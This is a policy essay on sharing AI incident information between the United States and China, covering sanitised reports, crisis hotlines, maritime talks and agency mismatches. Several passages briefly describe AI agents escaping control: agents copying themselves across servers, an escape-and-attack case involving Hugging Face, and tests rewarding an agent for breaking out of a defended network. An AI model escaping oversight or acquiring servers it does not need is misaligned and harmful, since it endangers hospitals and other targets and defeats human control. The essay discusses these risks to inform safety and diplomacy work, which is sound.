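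One worry about sharing information is proliferation, the spread of knowledge that helps a rival build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how advanced a country's AI is, against the wishes of that country's government, even if the rival learns nothing about how to build it. The rival could then invest in countering a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it has less to fear.

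Guest and Williams judge nearly every subject by whether people can discuss it without using private technical details or private knowledge of what models can do. If they can, the subject is probably safe.

| Theme | Lower-risk subjects | Where the risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and attempts to break a model's safeguards | How one company audits its models, which may show how it built them |
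| National rules | Whether one regulator or several works better | Which dangers regulators should tackle first |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from other countries | When researchers should hold back results | How companies guard model weights |
| How AI could cause a disaster | Published research | Failures in unreleased models |
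| Technical safety | Detecting abnormal behaviour, safe interaction between AI systems, keeping AI from seeking power | Methods that also make models more useful |
| Safety tests | Whether a model can evade human control | Whether a model can help with weapons |

Testers who want to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon often try hard to get that help from it, using clever prompts or extra training. Explaining the method to a rival would teach the rival how to get the same help. Guest and Williams thought a rival would gain much less from learning to test whether a model could escape human control, since it is hard to see how anyone would turn such a model against a chosen enemy.

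The distinction between escaping and attacking looks weaker after 2026, because the same agents did both in the Hugging Face case. A test that checks whether an agent notices a blocked permission and stops is still fairly safe to share, but one that rewards the agent for finding a way out of a well-defended network is much closer to hacking practice.

The paper also discusses accidental signals. If a company mentions that it has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous capability, listeners may conclude, "rightly or wrongly", that the models now have it. If the American team keeps raising AI cyberattacks, the Chinese team may suspect that the Americans have seen something new. Incident talks would produce many such signals, and listeners would take an official's remark more seriously than a professor's. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants after a meeting to help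 them notice if they have formed a distorted view of the other side's abilities.

It isn't clear that knowing more about each other's progress would make the two countries race harder. Guest and Williams compared two mathematical models of an AI race. In one, more disclosure made the race more dangerous. In the other, it did so only when a small lead greatly improved the chance of finishing first. Security agencies tend to assume the worst about rivals, so accurate information could also calm them. The paper reasonably treats the direct danger to national security as the stronger reason for caution.

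### Ways to share less

The simplest method is to sanitise a report by removing whatever would expose sources, methods, capabilities or trade secrets. Microsoft now does this when it warns Chinese security companies about flaws in its software. It used to send members of a partnership programme details of flaws at least 24 hours before releasing the patches, so that they could prepare defences for their customers. It changed this after hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers and investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but has not announced what it found. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, now get a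 general written description instead of code that demonstrates the flaw.

That protects people who haven't yet installed the patch. It also leaves honest Chinese security companies with less information, and their customers may stay exposed for longer. In an AI incident, the sender can limit this harm by keeping the instructions and removing the explanation, as with the water plants. But an engineer who doesn't know why an instruction works can't adapt it when the agent changes its behaviour.

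Handling labels, such as the colours that computer emergency teams already use, take little effort to use and prevent careless forwarding, but they can't override a law that requires the recipient to report. Even contracts have failed to keep such information private. In 2012, Microsoft accused a Chinese partner of breaking a non-disclosure agreement and exposing a major flaw in Windows. A very strict label can also make a warning useless if it stops CNCERT from telling the technician at the water plant what to disconnect.

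A government might delay reporting an AI incident until a flaw has been fixed or a police operation has ended. Microsoft's Chinese partners, for example, now receive descriptions of flaws at the same moment as the patch. Some danger remains even then, because many hackers study new patches and attack organisations that are slow to install them. A delayed report comes too late to help contain the incident, but others can still learn from it. A Chinese engineer would learn almost as much from the Hugging Face case in November as in July.

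Governments can also combine many incidents into totals. The American count of 39 disclosed flaws reveals no source or target, but readers can't tell from it how many other flaws the agencies kept secret. Totals from a small number of incidents may not hide much either. If a table lists one AI failure at an American port, everyone in the industry will know which port. Patterns across entries can also expose a secret that no single entry contains, as the Ministry of State Security discovered when outsiders compared its database's publication dates with American ones. The database later stopped offering its old monthly reports. A safer yearly table would use broad categories and leave out any with fewer than, say, five cases.

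Invented cases protect almost all intelligence, because nobody has to confirm that an event happened or explain how they know about it. They are useful for testing procedures but teach little about how AI fails, because a scenario contains only the failures its author thought of. The author may also borrow from a secret case unintentionally, so it would be sensible for an outsider without access to secrets to write the scenario and for each government to check it privately before the meeting.

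A trusted go-between could compare information that neither government wants to show the other. If each had a list of servers it thought a runaway agent was using, the go-between could take both lists and return only the servers that appear on both. Each side would learn which servers the other also suspected, but not what else was on the other's list. Scrambling the addresses first wouldn't hide them from the go-between, because the older, most common kind has only about four billion possible addresses, and a computer can try them all. Cryptographers have better methods of finding matches, some of which don't need a go-between.

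In aviation, NASA has served as a third party since 1976, collecting American pilots' confidential safety reports and removing their names, because pilots were reluctant to confide in the regulator that could punish them. The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on a third party they both trust. It would also be an attractive target for other intelligence services. Cary and Del Rosso make this objection to a shared American database of flaws and attacks, since a foreign government that got into it could see which of its operations the defenders had noticed. A third party would probably work best for old or invented cases, where a leak would do little harm.

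### Whether safety knowledge helps a rival

Someone who distrusts all of these methods could argue that even harmless-looking exchanges help the other side, because better knowledge of failures makes AI more reliable, and militaries and intelligence agencies want reliable AI. Lim and Kok report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a September essay that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". The same essay called for slowing down in the name of safety. Anyone who agrees with him about the lead has a reason to see every improvement in Chinese AI as a drawback.

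Guest and Williams give some evidence for this view. Training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and a much better product. Research into how models work internally, done partly for safety, seems to have helped engineers build models that can handle longer texts. Methods for testing whether an AI agent can survive on its own might help someone build a better agent.

Some former officials value the talks for insight into China, and at least one of them wants that insight for more than safety. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, warned that without dialogue Americans would not learn "how to exploit" China's vulnerabilities. Chow reported the remark in a Hong Kong newspaper, and Chinese participants will probably remember it.

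The argument for sharing safety knowledge is that some failures hurt both countries, wherever they start. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could attack American hospitals, so Americans benefit when Chinese engineers detect it sooner. The case is strongest for knowledge that constrains a model without making it more capable, such as how to spot abnormal behaviour or stop an agent from acquiring money and servers it doesn't need. Safe interaction between AI systems is also a good subject for the dialogue, because agents from the two countries will interact on the same networks and neither country can make that safe alone.

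Nuclear weapons offer an encouraging precedent for sharing a safety idea while keeping its details secret. In the early 1960s, American engineers began to fit weapons in Europe with coded locks, later known as permissive action links, so that a thief or a rogue officer couldn't set one off. American officials soon described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. A lock on a Soviet warhead would protect Americans without making the warhead more powerful. The Americans kept the circuits secret, since anyone who understood them might find a way around the lock. Sharing even the idea carried some risk, because a country that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely.

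In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Neither had to show the other how its safeguards worked, and an AI agreement could copy these terms almost exactly.

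The comparison fails mainly because an AI safeguard is often part of what makes the model useful. Nobody could have built a better bomb by studying the idea of a lock, but a developer who learns to make an agent follow instructions more faithfully has a better agent. Capability levels are also more sensitive in AI. By 1971 each side knew roughly what the other's warheads could do, whereas an incident report may give a rival its first good evidence of what an unreleased model can do. A promise like the 1971 one would also be much harder to check for AI. The 1971 promise was partly checkable because nuclear explosions are hard to hide, while an AI incident may leave no trace outside a company's logs.

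In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began to work together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated some of the equipment in Beijing. The programme ended soon afterwards amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. Better locks and cameras for Chinese nuclear stores were a fairly harmless subject and clearly in America's interest, but the exchange looked suspicious because the laboratories also designed weapons. Organisers of AI talks should therefore choose the participating institutions as carefully as the topics.

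### Which subjects belong in which talks

Participants in a track 1.5 meeting can safely discuss incidents that a company has already described publicly, if the flaws involved have been fixed. They can also discuss invented cases, severity scales and message forms, and run simple tests of whether an agent respects a limit, provided both sides use open models. They should agree beforehand not to discuss unpatched flaws, unreleased models or how anyone detected an incident. The chair should be able to stop a speaker who strays into these subjects, because an engineer absorbed in an explanation may not notice.

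Live warnings, lists of suspicious servers and statements about who was responsible need official channels because they often draw on secrets, and only a government can decide to release even part of a secret. Karson and Koh would exclude intelligence exchange even from the official incident channel, which is sensible as long as officials may still send conclusions that rest on intelligence. Officials should also handle any discussion of tests for dangerous abilities. The two governments plan to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). For biological weapons or hacking, they could compare who must run the tests and who sees the results, without explaining how to get a model to show the ability.

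Neither side will share its intelligence sources, its zero-days, the gaps in its own defences, or how its companies guard model weights. A track 1.5 group would waste its time asking, and might appear to be spying. The only exception could be an occasional zero-day. If a runaway agent were already using a flaw against hospitals in both countries, defenders would soon find the flaw anyway, so an American official who had wanted to keep it secret would have much less to lose by telling Beijing.

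## Political and bureaucratic obstacles

Even if a warning gives away no secrets, someone on the other side has to answer it. Since 1998 the United States and China have set up at least four emergency lines, one each for their presidents, their defence ministries, collisions in space and cybercrime. The equipment works, but Chinese officials have often declined to talk during the crises Washington wanted the lines for, and they could easily do the same with a channel for AI incidents.

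### What happened when Washington called

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) covers most of the record. The 2009 case below comes from *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

| When | What had happened | How Chinese officials responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts |
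| April 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | Nobody picked up at first, and the two sides spoke some 24 hours later |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing feared that Trump would start a conflict before the US election | China's top general took a call from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, who reassured him |
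| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Military leaders did not take American calls, and China cancelled several series of talks |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States | The defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin |

The 2022 cancellations also covered law enforcement and climate change, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the AI dialogue in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit.

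Chinese officials answered the calls of 1999 and 2001 late, although Karson and Koh write that the calls went unanswered. The ambassador in Beijing made the 2001 call, and it did not go over the presidential line. The difference between a late answer and no answer may not matter much for AI, because an agent copying itself from server to server could do most of its damage in 12 hours.

The Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries agreed on in 2008, is slow to connect senior officials. One capital sends a request, and the two sides then arrange an encrypted call. Karson and Koh say that this takes 48 hours' notice. Fortune says instead that the receiving side has 48 hours or more to respond, but that nothing prevents the officials from talking at once. If Fortune is right, shortening a notice period wouldn't fix the delay, because Chinese leaders could have answered sooner and chose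 not to. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready and then didn't.

Part of the explanation is how China makes decisions. In the interview *China: Nuclear Crisis Communications and Risk Reduction* (2024), Carnegie Endowment researcher Tong Zhao describes reports that a telecommunications office in the leadership compound receives messages on the defence lines and decides which military body should see them. Lower-level officials have little authority to reply. According to Freeman and McFarland, they could also be accused of being under foreign influence if they dealt directly with another government, so they wait until the leadership settles on a position.

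Chinese strategists also distrust the purpose of the calls. In their view, a hotline is like a seatbelt for a speeding driver, and Americans who can always call afterwards will feel free to sail and fly closer to China. Chen (2023) adds in *A Crisis in Communication* that Chinese military writing from 2020 recommends using an unavoidable crisis for political ends, which gives leaders a reason not to de-escalate too early.

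The one clear success in the table suggests that Beijing wants to talk when the Americans have information it badly wants. In 2020 Chinese leaders feared an attack, and Milley could tell them whether one was planned. In 1999 and 2023 the Americans were calling about something they had just done to China, and Chinese leaders had a grievance to press.

Whether Chinese officials would take a call about an AI incident could depend on the kind of incident. If criminals were using a stolen American model against hospitals in both countries, a warning would help Chinese officials at once, and they would probably take the call. If an American company's agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might see the call as another attempt to escape the consequences. That is also the case in which Beijing would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

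### The 2015 cyber agreement

During Xi's state visit in September 2015, the two governments promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It covered only theft committed "with the intent" of giving companies an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

Even at first, the promise's effect was unclear. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

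An agreement on AI incidents could fail in the same way if officials had to judge motives before applying it. If each government promised to report any model that had escaped "unintentionally", the first serious case would start an argument about whether somebody had let the model out on purpose. The governments would have much less to argue about if they promised instead to report any model running on servers its developer did not control.

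### The agreement that kept going

The two militaries have had more success with regular meetings about safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the governments signed in January 1998. The agreement brings together officers who deal with encounters between ships and aircraft. Normally, a working group meets twice a year and a larger session takes place once a year (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

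The two militaries' maritime safety talks deal with routine matters. Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) reports that at a three-day meeting in Hawaii in November 2025, officers reviewed typical encounters at sea and in the air, checked how both sides were applying a set of safety rules, and discussed topics for the next year. The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* reports that after the May 2026 meeting, the Chinese navy said the two sides agreed that good communication helps front-line troops avoid misjudging each other.

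Godek and Elmgren conclude that the United States and China can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The last condition is probably the most important. Both navies have crews who could die in a collision, and they can discuss how close their ships should come to each other without either side accepting the other's claims in the South China Sea.

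The meetings have still stopped more than once. Chen reports that the Chinese delegation did not appear in 2020 after a disagreement over the agenda, and that China cancelled the 2022 talks after Pelosi's visit. Chen expected any new official mechanism to be disrupted in a similar way. That was a reasonable prediction in February 2023, but the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. Restarting a suspended dialogue with a settled format may be easier than creating a new one.

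The meetings also do not prevent every accident. In 2000 Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, called the agreement a successful confidence-building measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, but the collision near Hainan occurred less than a year later.

Some of this would carry over to AI. Engineers could review old incidents as the officers do, and setting the next agenda at the end of each meeting might prevent a dispute like the one in 2020. But the differences are larger. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it and both navies have a record, whereas the only evidence of an AI failure may be in one company's logs. Sailors also had international rules for avoiding collisions long before 1998, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The officers in the room command the ships or work for those who do, while an AI dialogue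 would have to persuade companies to change how they operate.

The agreement is therefore a good model for reviewing past incidents, but it offers little help with live warnings. The space line may be a better guide for those. According to Zhao, the American military's space operations centre can warn its Chinese counterparts of satellite collisions directly, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy.

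### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants warnings from Beijing but has shown little interest in new rules. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

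Many Americans suspect that Beijing would use the talks to delay. According to Kimmel, they argue that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which suits China in some areas, and that an announcement lets Beijing look responsible without doing much. Kimmel adds that American officials may also have reasons to talk without acting.

American officials also worry about making concessions, which Beijing may demand only after the channel is open. The Chinese military suspended exchanges after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again in January 2010. The Congressional Research Service describes a repeated cycle in which the Chinese military breaks off contact and then gains leverage from choosing when to resume. If Washington came to depend on an AI channel, Beijing could gain leverage in the same way by suspending it.

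The American position looks lopsided to China because the United States wants it to report its accidents while denying it advanced chips. At the 2024 Geneva talks, Chinese officials responded to the technology restrictions by proposing joint AI research projects, according to China-US Focus. The American proposal of September 2026 left out chip controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

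Definitions cause suspicion in both governments. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Chinese officials also have reason to examine definitions closely, because one that seems neutral can put most of the burden on one country. If every misuse of a published model counted as an incident for its developer's government, China would have far more to report, since its companies publish so many models. If only escapes from internal tests counted, most of the cases known so far would be American. A fair list would need to include some incidents of both kinds.

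A dispute over access could be even harder to settle. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a system's safety without access to it, according to Asia Society. People in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology. Meanwhile, American companies work closely with their government, which strengthens Beijing's impression that the companies are part of the national security system.

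Beijing also wants AI to be governed through the United Nations and bodies that China leads. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025, and Xi has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China-US Focus describes this partly as an effort to keep American companies and officials from dominating the rules, and partly as an appeal to developing countries. Beijing could still respond to American warnings through a bilateral channel while calling for UN leadership. Zhao observes that China tends to use multilateral meetings for publicity and private, bilateral contact for substance.

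### Agencies that do not match

Even if both governments wanted the channel to work, they would have trouble deciding who should speak to whom. Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, because neither government has an institution that combines technical knowledge, security powers, diplomacy and access to the leader. Different people often hold the skills to test a model and the authority to give orders about it.

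| What the channel needs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| People who can test models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT |
| Power over a model's release | No agency clearly has it | The CAC, for generative AI services |
| Security knowledge | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | The state security and police ministries, and the armed forces |
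| Contact with the other government | Treasury leads, while the State Department has the diplomats | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Access to the leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

The mismatch begins with the most senior officials. Bessent's counterpart, He Lifeng, is responsible for trade and finance. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology, and Cai Qi sits on the party commission above the CAC. He Lifeng may therefore be able to promise Bessent a channel but unable to make the CAC staff it. Bessent has a similar problem, since his staff is small and many agencies want to take part.

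The technical bodies do not match either, since CAISI is a single government office and CnAISDA is a network of institutions. An American engineer looking for a counterpart might find that a capable scientist in Shanghai has no power to call a cloud company, while the CAC official who has that power needs the scientist to explain the message.

Some of the people who know most about dangerous AI failures could not easily attend. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Their staff could tell a Chinese delegation very little about what they know.

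Asia Society blames the weakness of the 2024 Geneva talks largely on the absence of the agencies that understood the models. Diplomats and White House staff ran the talks without them, so the leaders' endorsement produced "a channel, not a process". The arrangement ended with the Biden administration. Asia Society's explanation is plausible, but the new administration might have dropped the talks even if they had been better staffed.

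The gap also matters less for warnings than for broader agreements. The two governments did not have to reorganise their space agencies before one operations centre could warn another of a collision. For AI, two well-chosen duty desks would be a start, provided that the staff at each knew whom to contact in an emergency. A track 1.5 group could help to find those people, because its members do not have to be formal equals. It could bring together a CAISI engineer, a CAC official and a Shanghai scientist without either government having to decide who outranks whom. Asia Society notes that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, so even introductions would be useful.

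### Whether a semi-official dialogue would do better

A semi-official dialogue avoids some of these problems because the governments do not have to decide which ministry leads, and participants can discuss a warning without asking for anything in return. Chen recommends such meetings because they require little commitment, help officers notice where they use words differently, and let them get to know each other personally. But officials who attend in a private capacity still need permission from their governments, which can withdraw it.

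American consulates may take extra weeks to run security checks on visa applicants who work on sensitive technology, which could delay a meeting called soon after an incident. Meeting in a third country such as Singapore would avoid that delay, though leading Chinese AI staff would still need approval to leave China. A law that Congress passed in 1999 also restricts what the Pentagon may show the Chinese military, so American organisers would want a lawyer to check the programme for any session that included uniformed officers from both countries.

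A crisis would test the format most severely. Freeman and McFarland want Washington to support contacts that Beijing is unlikely to suspend, and unofficial ones are among the best candidates. Their main evidence comes from 2020, when participants in track 2 talks told the Pentagon how worried Chinese leaders were, and Milley's call followed. The participants helped American officials realise that a call was necessary and know what to say, though they did not calm anyone by themselves.

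A track 1.5 group might manage half of this. If the Chinese officials stayed away, as they eventually did from the nuclear talks, the academics could still tell their governments what the other side feared, but they would lose the people who know how the duty desks work. There are also fewer American hosts than there were. Freeman and McFarland both worked at the US Institute of Peace until it shut down, and they describe the Wilson Center, another congressionally funded institution with a long record of such exchanges, as hollowed out.

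Semi-official talks also attract the same criticism at home as official ones. American critics have long complained that China learns more from contact than it gives away. Larry Wortzel, a former army attaché in Beijing, argued in 1999 that military exchanges had helped China to modernise its forces. Schriver, who had praised the maritime agreement, thought the wider programme had "failed miserably" to give insight into China's military plans. Critics could easily make the same complaint about talks in which American engineers explain why an AI agent ignored its instructions.

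Those who favour engagement answer that it serves American interests. Kelly and Beall, who describe their unofficial talks in China on AI risks in *Ahead of Beijing*, insist that working together on dangers neither country can manage alone "is not a concession". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. These are good reasons to meet, but they won't satisfy a critic who wants to know what the engineers said. The organisers could answer part of that question by publishing their list of forbidden subjects, which wouldn't reveal anyone's remarks.

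### Is another hotline worth having?

Freeman and McFarland think Washington should stop expecting crisis lines to work in a crisis. They say Beijing values negotiating a new line more than the line itself, because the talks help repair relations after a dispute. They think Washington should keep negotiating for that reason, and because the lines are useful for routine business. If they are right, the AI channel that the presidents agreed on in September may already have served much of its diplomatic purpose for Beijing.

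Supporters cite the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet ambassador gave urgent messages to a telegraph company's runner and, as Ruhl recounts in Lawfare, could only pray that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments set up a direct link the following year and used it during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argues against waiting for an AI crisis before setting up a similar link. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for regular contact in the title of a later article, *Before the first AI crisis*, which says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

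Experience with Beijing shows that regular test calls are not enough to make a hotline useful. For years, Chinese staff answered the Pentagon's test calls and said thank you, but would not discuss anything serious. Routine contact seems more likely to help when the messages contain something the other side can use, as satellite warnings do, and when the person who receives them may act without asking a minister.

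Chen draws nearly the opposite conclusion and would reserve hotlines for true emergencies, so that Beijing comes to see a call as a legitimate last resort. That is sensible for presidents and generals, who should not call each other about a minor software fault, but it would be a mistake for engineers on a duty desk. The two governments could follow both pieces of advice by using the technical exchange routinely and saving the political line for emergencies.

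### The usual remedies

Proposals for the AI channel mostly rely on fixed meeting dates, civilian hosts, a narrow scope and regular tests. Fixed dates have a fairly good record because officials do not need a new political decision for each meeting and have a schedule to return to after an interruption. Freeman and McFarland cite the older example of the regular talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s, when their governments did not recognise each other, until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. The talks were reportedly little more than organised shouting matches, yet they are credited with lowering the risk of war several times. Fixed dates do not guarantee attendance, however, and the Chinese delegation stayed away in 2020.

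Civilian hosts offer less protection than Karson and Koh hope. China's cancellations in 2022 included climate talks, which had nothing to do with the military. In 2014 China pulled out of a cybersecurity working group after the United States charged Chinese military hackers. Civilian agencies are still the better choice, mainly because they deal with the companies. But a new president can replace everyone involved on the American side, so the agencies would also need someone to provide continuity. Freeman and McFarland suggest a nonpartisan coordinator for relations with China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on from one administration to the next.

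A narrow scope keeps arguments about chips and distillation in other meetings, and people with experience of official talks seem to favour it. Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate 12 topics for an AI dialogue. Only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software scored above 50 per cent for feasibility. Six people from unofficial talks were more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample of 13 people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, is not conclusive, but the gap suggests that experts who have never had to get a text approved by a ministry may be too optimistic.

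Zhao gives a reason not to narrow the talks too soon. Chinese leaders find it easier to endorse a general principle, such as keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their endorsement then encourages officials to discuss details. The leaders have now endorsed an AI incident channel, so the experts can reasonably start on procedure. If Chinese officials hesitate, their American counterparts may do better to ask for a general statement from China's leaders than to press for another clause in the form.

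Regular tests should check whether people can answer, as well as whether the line works. Once a quarter, one side could send a mock warning at an inconvenient hour with a real question, such as which office would contact a cloud company, and the receiver would have an hour to reply. Ruhl's proposal for a text-based hotline would make this easier, because the receiver could acknowledge a message without giving a formal response. A duty officer in Beijing may never have the authority to discuss an AI incident with an American, but could probably get permission in advance to press a button that means "received, and we are looking into it".
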